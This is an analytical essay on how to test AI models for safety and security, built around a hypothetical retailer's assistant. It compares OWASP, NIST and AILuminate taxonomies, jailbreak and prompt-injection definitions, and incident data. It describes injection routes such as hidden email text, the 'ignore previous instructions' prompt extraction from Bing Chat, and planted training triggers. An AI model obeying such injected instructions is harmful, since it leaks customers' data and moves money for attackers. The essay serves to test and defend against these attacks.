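Other pressures can also narrow testing. One tester in *Organization Matters* worked for a social media company and could discuss only the keywords on an assigned list. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the "second least" compliant in AI safety, to avoid regulators' attention without sacrificing customer experience. Neither problem came from treating safety as security. Even the idea of red teaming as a search, which most of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees shared, drew heavily on reinforcement learning, a branch of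 machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error.

There is a better case for separate tests. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) recommends red teaming to identify failures and field testing to find out to what extent they occur in regular use. The retailer could let several hundred real customers use the assistant for a month, then check who received refunds and who gave up. With enough customers, this might reveal the unequal refunds, which imitating the fraudster would not. But the paper recommends including both methods in one programme, so its proposal doesn't require separate organisations.

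### Gaps between separate teams

People who favour a single assessment reply that separate teams will miss problems that involve both safety and security. The retailer's safety team might find the leaked address in a transcript, record it as a model error and ask for more training. Its security team might search the support mailbox for hidden instructions but never see the transcript. Neither would find the fraudster's line in the delivery notes. Both teams might also miss a hidden instruction to insult the next customer if the safety team tested only ordinary complaints and the security team looked only for theft.

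The evidence for such gaps is mostly indirect. After the 2023 DEF CON competition, CSET warned that because definitions of red teaming vary widely, a red-teamed model is not necessarily both safe and secure. In *Organization Matters*, outside contractors described their work as imitating hackers, while a tester at a technology company described evaluating how systems and users respond. A company that hired only one of these groups could easily get a narrower test than it expected.

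But one of the most serious failures in that study had a different cause. Contractors testing a weather forecasting system generated false disaster reports and used a back door to pause its sensors. Managers thought the false reports might be useful for publicity, then ordered the attacks to stop because they wanted the defending team to win. Merging safety and security teams would not have solved the problem, because the same testers had found both the harmful content and the break-in.

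Lin and colleagues largely accept the argument about gaps. They recommend mixed teams, red teaming for both kinds of failure and a joint response to incidents. These recommendations draw on a framework by Qi and colleagues for managing safety and security together. Lin and colleagues want to keep the definitions and methods distinct but don't ask for separate departments.

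## The case for two separate objectives in one assessment

The retailer could also hire one team to test its support assistant and give two verdicts, one on the harm the assistant might do to people and one on what an attacker could do to the assistant. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue for this kind of arrangement in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. They write about risk management as a whole, including regulation and research funding, but their argument also applies to testing. They accept that people will keep defining safety and security differently, and ask only that anyone who manages AI risks name and cover both objectives.

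### Four differences between the objectives

According to Qi and colleagues, safety work protects people and their surroundings from the system, while security work protects the system from malicious outsiders. For the retailer, the safety objective covers customers who might receive insults, dangerous advice or unfair refund decisions. The security objective covers the order records, the refund tool, and the assistant's hidden instructions and guardrails.

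Lin and colleagues sort failures mainly by intent, which made the leaked address hard to classify. If we instead ask what needs protection, one leak can count against both objectives. It is a security failure because the order records are no longer confidential, and a safety failure because the person whose address leaked has reason to worry about who might turn up at their door. An address that leaks through a simple mix-up may still count only as a safety failure, since no malicious outsider is involved. This matters less in a joint assessment, because the same team would report the leak either way.

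The objectives also have different threat models. Security specialists assume that someone is attacking, while safety researchers have mostly studied accidents, though Qi and colleagues see them paying more attention to attackers. Some users fall in between, such as people who provoke a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun. Qi and colleagues mention Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which failed in 2016 after users provoked it this way. A bored teenager might well do the same to the retailer's assistant.

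Testing a safeguard separately against accidents and attacks gives a fairer picture of it. Suppose a filter stops nearly all abusive replies to ordinary complaints, but anyone can get past it by asking for the insult in code. A security tester might dismiss the filter as broken. In Qi and colleagues' view, it works for safety but fails for security, so the retailer should keep it but not rely on it against attackers. They warn that organisations that want only strong defences may neglect cheap measures like this one.

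Safety evaluators usually estimate how often things go wrong in ordinary use, while security assessors look for the worst an attacker could achieve. The retailer would want to know both how many customers a month will get an abusive reply and how much money a fraudster could take.

Finally, safety and security differ in governance and liability. In aviation, safety rules deal with aircraft and how crews operate them, while security measures include passenger screening and reinforced cockpit doors. American research funders have drawn a similar line in AI. The National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded such research separately. At the retailer, the head of customer service might answer for rude replies and the head of IT for fraudulent refunds. Each could see what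 to fix from a report with separate verdicts on safety and security.

The law may also treat the two kinds of failure differently. If the retailer had installed no guardrails and the assistant's advice about a heater caused a fire, an American court could, with some caveats, hold the company liable. If the retailer had followed best practice and a user had deliberately bypassed the guardrails to cause harm, the court might decide that the user's actions broke the causal link to the company. Qi and colleagues add that the industry has no settled best practice for stopping such attacks, which makes it easier for a company to shift the blame. In such a dispute, a retailer would need records of both kinds of test.

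### How a security failure leads to harm

Qi and colleagues connect the two objectives through a causal chain. An attacker compromises part of a system, the system behaves abnormally, and people outside it suffer. The fraudster's line in the delivery notes, for example, leads the assistant to reveal another customer's address, which puts that customer at risk if anyone misuses it. The chain starts with a security failure and ends in the kind of harm that safety work tries to prevent. Qi and colleagues therefore hold that security is often a precondition of safety.

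A joint team could test every step from the planted text to the harm. It would plant a line in the delivery notes, check whether the assistant obeyed it, and work out what a real customer could lose. It could also find the step at which the attack fails. If the retailer limited every lookup to the customer's own orders, the assistant might still obey hidden text but would have no other customer's address to reveal. The team would record that the security weakness remained but could no longer cause this harm.

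Many attacks, however, harm nobody. Someone who extracts the assistant's hidden instructions may learn only that the retailer wants it to be polite. Perfect security also would not stop the assistant from insulting honest customers or granting refunds unequally. A safety failure can also lead to a security failure, as when a model invents the name of a software package and a criminal then publishes malware under that name. A team that tested security first and assumed that safety would follow could miss these problems.

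### Evidence that people neglect an unnamed objective

The two objectives are closely linked, but Qi and colleagues think security gets lost when "safety" is used to cover both. Researchers might call for AI safety rules with attackers in mind, while policymakers who are used to treating safety and security separately write rules that deal only with accidents. They give three examples of what can go wrong, some much stronger than others.

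Medical devices are the best example. American device makers already had to manage safety risks under federal quality rules. According to Qi and colleagues, the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to ensure that manufacturers considered cybersecurity, and in 2022 Congress passed a law requiring them to. Engineers testing for safety might check thoroughly whether an insulin pump delivers the right dose and never ask whether a stranger could send it commands by radio.

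The rules in this example did leave security unnamed, but the example doesn't isolate the effect of that omission. Medical devices also became much more connected, so regulators would probably have needed new rules anyway. The 2014 guidance named cybersecurity, yet Congress still legislated eight years later, which suggests that naming an objective may achieve little unless somebody is required to meet it.

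In the second example, Chinese and Russian each use one word for both safety and security (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*). When the United States considered sharing nuclear technology with other countries, it could often share safety techniques more easily than security details, which might expose its own weaknesses. Negotiators therefore had to specify which they meant. Qi and colleagues expect similar confusion in international talks on "AI safety". The example is good evidence that negotiators need clear definitions, but it does not show that Chinese or Russian officials neglected either objective. A single word might even encourage people to think about both.

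The weakest example is a count of words in the 2023 report on Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. Qi and colleagues found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, and none of the five referred to the security of AI. They believe that developers' reports often say little about security, and they also cite reports from OpenAI and Google. But researchers can describe attacks at length under headings such as "red teaming" without using the word "security". Only a close reading of the reports could establish what the developers had left untested.

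All three examples are about neglecting security. Supporters of separate teams worry more that security testers will neglect bias and everyday harm, and there is no evidence of that in these examples. Still, writing both objectives into a test plan takes very little effort, so the retailer does not need strong evidence to justify it.

### The OWASP guide and its four layers

Other security specialists want more than two objectives. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free resources on software security, released the first version of its *AI Testing Guide* on 26 November 2025, with the guiding principle that "Security is not sufficient, AI Trustworthiness is the real objective." Kumar (2025), in *OWASP AI Testing Guide 2025*, explains that trustworthiness combines security, privacy and "responsible AI", which includes fairness, transparency and the avoidance of toxic output. Responsible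 AI therefore covers much of what safety evaluators test.

The guide contains 32 test cases, which OWASP divides into four layers according to the part of the system they examine.

The application layer is the largest, with 14 tests of the finished product's inputs and outputs. Some cover prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data and agents that exceed their limits. Others cover bias, made-up facts, toxic replies and users who trust the system too much. All four of the retailer's failures would fall under this layer.

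The seven tests in the model layer examine the model itself. For example, they check whether someone has tampered with its training data and whether it copes with inputs unlike anything in that data. For the second check, the retailer might test the assistant on complaints about a product launched last week.

The infrastructure layer has six tests of the software and services around the model. Testers look for altered components from outside suppliers, plug-ins that have more access than they should, and ways to exhaust the system's resources.

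Finally, five tests examine the data. They check whether training data leaks, contains harmful material or leaves out groups of people, and whether the operator collected more personal information than it needed or had consent to use.

The layers follow the parts of a system, so most of them include both tests for attacks and tests for other failures. The exception is the infrastructure layer, whose tests deal almost entirely with attacks. Judging by the titles, about ten of the 32 tests overall concern problems that can arise without an attacker. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* is narrower and covers mainly security.

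### An attack test and a bias test compared

According to Hacker Noob Tips' *OWASP AI Testing Guide v1*, every test case follows the same four steps: define the objective, run the test, interpret the response and recommend a repair. In *owasp-ai-testing*, the developer mastepanoski summarises the cases as instructions for AI agents. (The summary gives a total of 44 cases but lists only 32, the same number as in OWASP's own files.) The table shows the summary's versions of the tests for indirect prompt injection and bias.

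| Step | Indirect prompt injection | Content bias |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Find out whether text from outside sources can manipulate the system | Find out whether outputs discriminate by race, gender, age or another protected characteristic |
| Test | Hide instructions in emails, documents, web pages or their metadata | Send equivalent requests with different identity markers and compare the outputs |
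| Signs of failure | The system follows the hidden instructions or behaves differently after reading them | Some groups get different treatment, stereotyped language or less helpful answers |
| Repair | Keep outside text apart from the operator's instructions and limit the actions it can trigger | Check the training data for bias, monitor measures of fairness and hold regular audits |

The injection test gives the retailer a clear result. If the fraudster's hidden refund order works, the assistant has failed. After a repair, the testers can send the same email again.

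Suppose the bias test, which uses paired complaints under different names, shows a gap of 8 percentage points in refunds. mastepanoski lists different treatment of groups as a sign of failure but does not specify how large the difference must be. If the retailer allows a gap of up to 5 points, the assistant fails, and if it allows 10, the assistant passes. The retailer has to choose a limit and defend it, preferably before anyone sees the results. After a repair, the testers would need to repeat the whole comparison.

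### Whether "trustworthy" can be a test result

The bias test points to a more general objection to OWASP's aim. Two careful assessors could look at the same results and disagree about whether an assistant is trustworthy, because trustworthiness includes fairness, privacy, clear explanations, resistance to theft and much else. A penetration tester can report that a hidden line of text triggered a refund without raising this kind of disagreement.

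Supporters of the guide can reply that nobody has to test trustworthiness as a whole, because each test case has its own criterion. Some of these criteria are clear. For example, in one test Kumar describes, the operator puts a unique secret code into the training data. If the code later appears in the model's output, the model has leaked training data.

Two governments have taken a similar approach. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 26* requires government agencies to define pass and fail criteria for test cases, and to consider statistical techniques for systems whose output varies. Singapore's regulator, IMDA, has published a starter kit with separate tests for inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and hostile prompts, and testers set their thresholds before running any of them. The tests for undesirable content and data leakage also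 check whether replies are helpful, presumably because an assistant could avoid both failures by refusing every request.

This reply works for individual tests but doesn't settle the overall verdict. Suppose the retailer's assistant passed 31 of OWASP's tests and failed the one for indirect prompt injection. It would score 97 per cent, yet anyone who could send an email could take the retailer's money. Separate verdicts on safety and security, each listing the serious failures, would therefore be more useful to the retailer than a single verdict on whether the assistant was trustworthy.

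Some practitioners complain that the guide, at 250 pages, is too long. Larry Maccherone, founder of Transformation.dev, told ReversingLabs (2025), a software security firm, that security teams are "drowning in exhaustive laundry lists" they cannot carry out. His first rule would be that an agent must never have more access than the person it represents. That rule is a sensible security priority and would have protected the stranger's address, but it would not prevent insults or unequal refunds, so the safety tests are still needed.

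Frank Balonis, head of information security at the software company Kiteworks, was more positive, saying that the 32 cases give teams "something concrete to work with", as long as they treat the guide as a starting point. A small retailer could reasonably run only some of the cases. IMDA's procedure allows this because testers first identify which risks are relevant and how much testing each one needs. The retailer might still skip the bias test, but if the plan names both objectives, it would have to say so and give a reason.

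## How harmful content, bias, data leakage and prompt injection are related

Harmful content, bias, data leakage and prompt injection can overlap in a single event, although test plans often list them as four items of the same kind. Suppose a fraudster posts a product review containing a hidden instruction for the retailer's assistant to insult the next customer and reveal the previous customer's address. If the assistant obeys, the event involves prompt injection, harmful content and data leakage. One tester might record all three failures, while another might have to choose a single label and leave the other two out of the results.

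The terms overlap because they describe different kinds of things. Prompt injection is a way of making the assistant fail, while harmful content and data leakage are bad results that people suffer. Bias is a pattern that exists only across many outputs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* calls prompt injection "a vector to a range of negative impacts", including bias, harmful content and the disclosure of sensitive information.

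### A grid of routes and outcomes

The retailer can sort its assistant's failures in a grid, with routes down the side and outcomes across the top. The first route is ordinary use, when nobody is trying to make the assistant misbehave. The second and third are jailbreaks and indirect injections. The last is poisoned data, which someone has tampered with before the assistant learns from it or consults it.

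The table has a column for wrongful actions, such as the fraudster's refund, because none of the four usual terms covers them. It also has a column for bias, though each entry there describes a long series of decisions.

| Route | Harmful content | Data leakage | Wrongful action | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Insults a customer whose parcel is late | Confuses two orders and gives out a stranger's address | Refunds the same order twice | Grants refunds more readily to one ethnic group |
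| Jailbreak | Insults a teenager who asks for the insult in code | Reads out another customer's order during a role play | Approves a refund above the limit after a user talks it round | Rarely applies |
| Indirect injection | Obeys a hidden line in a review and insults the next customer | Obeys a line in the delivery notes and reveals an address | Obeys white text in an email and refunds the fraudster | Obeys a line in a shared document telling it to doubt customers from certain postcodes |
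| Poisoned data | Turns abusive at a trigger word that someone planted in its training data | Has learned from planted examples to add order details to certain replies | Relies on a forged policy that raises the refund limit | Has learned from falsified refund records to distrust one group |

The same address can leak through four very different events, so the retailer can't work out what to repair from a count of leaks. A count of successful injections records a cause but not its effects, so the retailer can't use it to find out whether customers received insults or the fraudster received money.

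A fix can also help across a row of the table, down a column, or in only one cell. A filter that looks for hidden text in emails helps across one row, whatever the attacker wanted. Limiting each lookup to the customer's own orders reduces leakage by any route, so it helps down the whole leakage column. Training the assistant to be polite to angry customers may improve only the top left cell.

Safety evaluators know the row for ordinary use best, and security assessors know the rows for injection and poisoned data best. Both test jailbreaks. Each group can therefore test a column only in the rows it knows and believe it has covered the whole column. For example, a safety team that sends a model a thousand furious complaints has tested for abuse in ordinary use, but not for abuse that a hidden line of text might trigger.

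The jailbreak cell for bias is nearly empty because a jailbreak normally affects one conversation. If a user provokes a racist remark, it counts as harmful content, not bias. Unequal treatment involves many decisions about many customers, so an attacker who wanted to cause it would need to influence something the assistant repeatedly reads or learns from.

Injection is harder to distinguish from poisoned data. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells tests for AI agents, OWASP now recognises that poisoning can occur wherever a system takes in, retrieves or reuses data, as well as in training. A forged policy document in the retailer's files could therefore be either. A false statement that the refund limit is £5,000 contains no instruction, but "approve every refund from this customer" does, and most testers would call it an indirect injection. An attacker can put both in one document,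 so testers need to record which one the assistant acted on.

### Whether a jailbreak is a kind of prompt injection

The grid has separate rows for jailbreaks and injections, but specialists disagree about whether the two are different. Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection in 2022, thinks they are different and complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking (Willison, 2024).

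*Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, from maxime.sh, reproduces Willison's definitions, which distinguish the two attacks by target. Jailbreaking targets the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection targets an application. Prompt injection works because the developer has concatenated, or joined, trusted instructions and untrusted text in a single prompt. Willison argues that without concatenation there is no prompt injection. Someone who downloads a bare model and gets it to write abuse has therefore jailbroken it without prompt injection, since there was no developer's prompt.

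OWASP defines prompt injection more broadly in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a ranked list of risks that it last revised in August 2026. Respan reports that the definition covers any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. Direct injection comes from the user, and indirect injection comes from outside material that the user neither wrote nor saw. Jailbreaking is direct injection meant to make the model break its safety rules.

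NIST takes a position between these two in its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, 2025). Its broadest term for attacks by a user is "direct prompting attacks". Some of these are direct prompt injections, in which the user's instructions compete with more trusted ones, such as the operator's. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack meant to get round restrictions on the model's output. An attack can be both a jailbreak and a direct prompt injection, or just one of them.

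| Event | Willison | OWASP | NIST AI 100-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user talks a bare model into writing abuse | Jailbreak | Jailbreak, and so also injection | Jailbreak |
| A customer tells the assistant to ignore the refund limit | Injection | Direct injection | Direct injection |
| White text in an email orders a refund | Injection | Indirect injection | Indirect injection |
| A warehouse employee's careless note makes the assistant reveal addresses | Neither, since nobody is attacking | Indirect injection | Neither, since nobody is attacking |

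The careless note counts as an injection only under OWASP's definition, which does not require an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine writes explicitly that the input may come from a legitimate user as well as a malicious one. This definition helps an investigator who can't find out why someone wrote the note, but a count of "injections" based on it may include accidents.

Willison's test works best in extreme cases. The retailer's assistant always joins trusted and untrusted text, because the retailer's instructions come before every customer's message. If a customer uses role play to make the assistant produce an insult, he may be defeating the model's safety training, the retailer's rule about politeness, or both. Testers can't easily tell which, because they see only the insult.

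IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats the two techniques as distinct but notes that each can help carry out the other. For example, a fraudster could hide a role play in an email, so that the injection delivers a jailbreak. OWASP's scheme has no obvious place for this, since it counts jailbreaks only among direct injections. IBM also describes how Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions by telling it to ignore previous instructions and then asking what was written at the start of the document above. Liu typed this himself, as many jailbreakers do, but he overrode Microsoft's instructions and obtained confidential text, which would count as a leak in the retailer's grid.

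Sander Schulhoff used to treat jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. In Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, he explains that a discussion on X changed his mind. Riley Goodside had demonstrated an attack that used invisible text, another user questioned whether it counted as prompt injection, and Willison explained how he distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking.

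NIST's scheme suits test reports best because testers can describe the attacker's access and aim separately. They can report that a customer typed the role play, that it contradicted the retailer's instructions and that it produced an insult, without having to decide whether it counts as an injection.

### Why prompt injection differs from SQL injection

Willison chose the name "prompt injection" because the attack resembles SQL injection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now warns against relying on this comparison. David C, its technical director for platforms research, called the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), because it leads experienced web security specialists to expect that prompt injection can be fixed completely.

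A *parameterised query* prevents SQL injection. Suppose the retailer's website lets customers look up an order by number, and a visitor types a number followed by a command to delete the order table. A badly written site pastes all this into its query, and the database carries out the command. A well-written site sends the database the query with a gap in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. The database cannot treat that text as a command, so it searches for an order whose number is the whole string and finds nothing.

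A language model, by contrast, receives the retailer's instructions and the customer's email as one sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token is likely to come next. David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview. The recruiter regards that line as data, but nothing inside the model enforces the difference between data and instructions.

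Developers can make prompt injection harder. They can train models to prioritize the operator's instructions, mark outside text as data or try to detect suspicious passages. David C sees all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is especially weak, because an attacker can keep rephrasing them.

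David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In the traditional confused deputy problem, an attacker with few privileges tricks a more privileged program into acting for them, and programmers can usually fix the program. With a language model, he argues, they can only reduce the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. He is careful to say that injection "may never" be fully preventable.

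Others in the field have come to the same opinion. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list, told ReversingLabs that when the list first appeared, prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, a problem developers could largely avoid with enough care. He now considers it unavoidable. Ariel Fogel of OWASP called it an "unresolved problem" at a London security conference in June 2026, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

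The retailer therefore can't treat the injection row of the grid as resolved. After a repair, the assistant may refuse the instructions in the fraudster's original email but still follow a reworded version. Knowing what an injection can cause is more useful than knowing that one particular injection now fails.

### How three lists divide the field

Testers usually start from a published list rather than drawing up their own grid, and the list they choose affects what they find. OWASP's list is for people who secure applications, and NIST AI 100-2 is for people who study attacks. A third list comes from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons released in December 2024 to compare chatbots.

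The 2026 edition of OWASP's list mixes attack routes, outcomes and design weaknesses. Prompt injection is first and sensitive information disclosure is second. The third entry, excessive agency, means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. Supply chain risks are fourth, and data or model poisoning is fifth. The sixth, unbounded consumption, means uncontrolled use that runs up costs or slows the service. Misinformation is seventh. The eighth, hidden context exposure, covers leaks of the operator's instructions and similar material. The ninth covers weaknesses in the numerical indexes (vectors and embeddings) that help a model find relevant documents. The tenth, improper output handling, means passing a model's output to other software without checking it.

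NIST AI 100-2 comes closest to the grid. It sorts attacks on generative AI partly by the attacker's means (such as tampering with the supply chain, direct prompting or indirect injection) and by the attacker's goal (making the system unavailable, corrupting its output, obtaining private information or enabling misuse). The fraudster's white text would be an indirect injection that corrupts what the system does. But the taxonomy covers only attacks, so it has no row for ordinary use.

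AILuminate classifies only the content of the model's reply. Its twelve hazards include violent crimes, suicide and self-harm, child sexual exploitation, hate, defamation, privacy and specialised advice, for example on medical or legal questions. The basic benchmark uses prompts that a user might type, so it does not test indirect injection. MLCommons has since developed a separate jailbreak benchmark, which measures how much worse models do on such hazards when someone attacks them.

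| | OWASP Top 10 (2026) | NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the list | A mixture of routes, outcomes and design weaknesses | The attacker's means and goal | The content of the reply |
| Prompt injection | First entry | Direct and indirect forms | No category |
| Harmful content | No entry of its own | Included if an attacker gets round restrictions to obtain it | Most of the twelve hazards |
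| Data leakage | Second and eighth entries | A goal of attackers | Privacy hazard, for personal information |
| Bias | A possible consequence of other entries | No main category | Hateful replies only, not unequal treatment |
| Misinformation | Seventh entry | Included if an attacker causes it | Partly, under defamation and specialised advice |

Bias has no clear place in any of them. In OWASP's list it appears as a consequence of something else. SC Media, in an article produced in partnership with OWASP, mentions biased outputs as a possible result of tampering with a model's supply chain. Infosecurity Magazine mentions them as a result of injection, and also lists biased data among the causes of misinformation. The retailer's unequal refunds might involve neither tampering nor injection, because the assistant could have learned from years of real decisions by prejudiced staff.

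Misinformation is easier to classify, but the lists define it differently. OWASP includes any wrong or unsupported output that looks credible enough to influence a person, a program or another agent. If the assistant wrongly told a customer that she had 60 days to return a heater, OWASP's seventh entry would cover the error. NIST AI 100-2 would cover it only if an attacker had caused it, for example by planting text that made the assistant summarise the returns policy wrongly. AILuminate would probably not cover it, because a returns deadline is neither defamatory nor dangerous specialised advice.

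A retailer could test its assistant against all three lists and still miss two of its original four failures. The leaked address and the fraudster's refund each fall under at least one list, but the unequal refunds and the insult to the customer with the late parcel don't clearly belong on any of them. Nobody attacked the assistant to provoke the insult, and AILuminate counts an insult as hate speech only if it demeans people for characteristics such as race or religion. OWASP does include toxic replies and bias in its separate *AI Testing Guide*, so a retailer that relied only on the better-known Top 10 would run a narrower test than OWASP recommends.

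Testers also mostly have to translate results from one list to another themselves. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP's new edition has an appendix matching its ten risks to nine other frameworks, but neither NIST AI 100-2 nor AILuminate is among them. A tool such as garak can regroup results under several lists if someone has labelled each probe correctly for each list.

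### OWASP's vote and its incident record

Until 2026, OWASP ranked its entries entirely by a vote among practitioners. For the new edition, OWASP (2026) compared practitioners' opinions with recorded incidents. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built classifiers to sort them, and 6,639 of the incidents contained enough detail to be sorted.

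The final ranking gave the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one quarter. The project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners, but they did want a large disagreement between the two to be able to change an entry's rank.

The vote and the incident record differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. They ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it was near the top in the incident record, and it rose from ninth place in the previous edition to seventh. Sensitive information disclosure ranked similarly in both.

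OWASP cannot have produced this order by taking a weighted average of positions. Injection, first in the vote and at best eleventh in the record, would have scored no better than 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Disclosure, about second in both, would have scored about 2 and taken first place. Presumably OWASP combined other scores, so that a wide lead in the vote could outweigh a poor position in the record. Readers need those scores as well as the weights to judge how much the incidents affected the order.

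OWASP attributes injection's low count to a "defense effect". In its report, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP reasons that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". If OWASP is right, the count is low because companies have spent money on defences, and injection would be much more common if they stopped.

This is plausible, but the count can't establish it. Ten recorded injections could be the successes from a million attempts or from twenty. To know which, OWASP would need the number of attempts that companies blocked, which public databases rarely include. Companies also work hard to prevent data leaks, yet leaks appear often in the same record, so OWASP would have to explain why defence reduces the injection count so much more than the leak count.

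Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* offers a rival explanation for the gap between voters and records. Security practitioners expect attackers, so they vote for injection, leakage and poisoning, while the record contains many failures with no attacker, in which a model was wrong and something downstream relied on its output. Mend.io, which sells security software, overstates its case by calling these failures the most expensive, since a count of incidents does not measure their cost. But its basic point is consistent with other collections. The MIT AI Risk Repository finds that about half of the reports in the AI Incident Database are tagged for intentional harm, which leaves many that nobody clearly intended. *RealHarm*, by Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, reviews publicly reported failures of language model applications and finds that misinformation is the most common hazard.

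Labelling may also explain some of the gap. When a hidden line in an email makes an assistant reveal customers' addresses, the retailer knows that the addresses got out and has to tell those customers, but it may never find the email. A public report will then describe a data leak, and a classifier that reads only the report will have no reason to call it an injection. OWASP's list includes both routes, such as injection, and outcomes, such as disclosure, so one incident can fit two categories. If OWASP's classifiers gave each incident one main label, even a report that mentioned both might end up under disclosure.

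Incident counts also depend on which incidents a collection admits. The public collection *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* leaves out harms that involve only bias or unfairness, unless they also involve something like stolen data or a hijacked account. It includes demonstrations by researchers and an entry for each of garak's probes, which are test methods, not events. OWASP may not have used this collection, but anyone who counted its entries would conclude that bias is rare. The AI Incident Database relies on voluntary reports, so the MIT AI Risk Repository warns of sampling bias.

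These explanations can all be partly true. Researchers could compare them by investigating how a few hundred incidents that OWASP filed under disclosure or excessive agency began. If many began with injected text, the labels have hidden much of the prompt injection problem. If very few did, either defences are working or attackers seldom use this route, and researchers would need records of blocked attempts to tell which.

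Until someone does this, the retailer should treat injection's first-place ranking mainly as a judgement by practitioners, not as a measurement of how often it happens. David C's argument about how models process text is a good reason to take that judgement seriously. Misinformation's seventh place is probably too low for a retailer whose assistant mostly answers questions, since both OWASP's record and RealHarm suggest that errors are frequent.

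### The same results in two groupings

Test results have the same problem as incident records. Their headline figures depend on whether someone groups them by route or by outcome. Suppose the retailer's testers run four tests of 100 attempts each. In two, they inject instructions through emails. In the third, they type requests for abusive text. In the fourth, they give the assistant the beginning of a passage from its training data to see whether it continues with confidential text.

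| Test | Route | Outcome | Successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected orders to insult a customer | Injection | Abuse | 30 |
| Plain requests for abuse | No injection | Abuse | 2 |
| Injected orders to reveal data | Injection | Leak | 20 |
| Replay of training data | No injection | Leak | 4 |

When the results are grouped by outcome, abuse succeeded in 32 of 200 attempts (16 per cent) and leaks in 24 of 200 (12 per cent). The retailer might conclude that it has two moderate problems of similar size and assign one team to politeness and another to privacy.

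Grouping the same 400 attempts by route shows that injection succeeded in 50 of 200 attempts (25 per cent), while attempts without injection succeeded in 6 of 200 (3 per cent). The retailer now appears to have one serious problem, the way its assistant handles emails. Both summaries are correct, but grouping by outcome hides that nearly nine-tenths of the successes came through injection.

Grouping by route also obscures the kind of harm that results. If the retailer knows only that injection succeeds 25 per cent of the time, it can't tell whether those attacks cause embarrassment or disclose a stranger's address. It needs all four results to decide what to repair first.

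The dispute over definitions can also change the figures. Suppose the testers add 100 jailbreaks that customers might type, and 10 produce abuse. Under OWASP's definition all 100 count as injections, so the injection rate falls from 25 per cent to 20 per cent (60 in 300). If the testers follow Willison and count jailbreaks separately from injection, the injection rate stays at 25 per cent and the rate for everything else rises from 3 per cent to about 5 per cent (16 in 300). A rival company could report a lower injection rate for an identical assistant by using the wider definition.

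Changing the mix of tests can raise the overall abuse rate even if the assistant is no ruder than before. If the testers tripled the number of injected instructions to insult a customer, and the same 30 per cent succeeded, the overall rate would rise from 16 per cent to 23 per cent (92 in 400).

To be comparable with other reports, a report has to give the route, intended outcome, number of attempts and number of successes for each test before combining any results. It also has to state whether "injection" includes jailbreaks and accidental instructions. Bias needs its own entry, with the groups compared and the size of the difference, because it can't meaningfully be added to a total of successful attacks.

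If the testers use a published list, they also need to name the edition. Respan points out that the code LLM06 meant excessive agency (agents with too much power) in OWASP's previous list and means unbounded consumption (which can lead to excessive bills) in the current one, so a retailer that compared "LLM06" results across the two would be comparing different risks. Respan also advises testers to label untested categories as untested, so that nobody mistakes them for passes. In the retailer's report, the cell for abuse through poisoned data should read "not tested", because the testers never examined how the assistant was trained.

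## Whether a jailbreak should be handled as a security vulnerability

When a tester jailbreaks the retailer's assistant, the retailer has to decide who should deal with it. If the retailer treats the jailbreak as a security vulnerability, someone rates its severity, the company fixes it and the testers try again. A jailbreak treated as a content problem may instead end up among complaints about rude replies. The decision also matters to outside researchers, because companies that offer *bug bounties*, or payments for reporting vulnerabilities, often pay nothing for jailbreaks. Some experts who spoke to Axios in 2025 considered jailbreaks a safety matter.

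### The broken guardrail and the attacker's gain

Qi and colleagues argue that a model's guardrail is itself a critical property of the system, so breaking it is a security failure even if the resulting text is useless. They are replying to critics of jailbreak research, who often use the example of asking a model how to build a bomb. The critics say that jailbroken models give naive and impractical answers, so the jailbreak puts nobody in danger. Qi and colleagues accepted in 2024 that jailbreaks did only moderate harm, but expected the harm to grow as models became more powerful. Researchers who had already studied how guardrails break would then be better prepared.

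This way of thinking is normal in security. A penetration tester who gets into a locked server room reports that the lock can be bypassed, even if the room is empty.

Opponents argue that a jailbreak matters only if the attacker gains something from it. Google (2023) excluded answers to harmful questions from the AI flaws it would pay for "when the answer is already available online". The garak paper objects instead that a model without a stated policy has no rules for a jailbreak to break.

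Suppose the retailer forbids its assistant to discuss hazardous chemicals. One user's jailbreak gets it to name two cleaning products that people should never mix, a warning already printed on the labels. Another user's gets it to supply a missing step in making a nerve agent, which can't be found in any public source.

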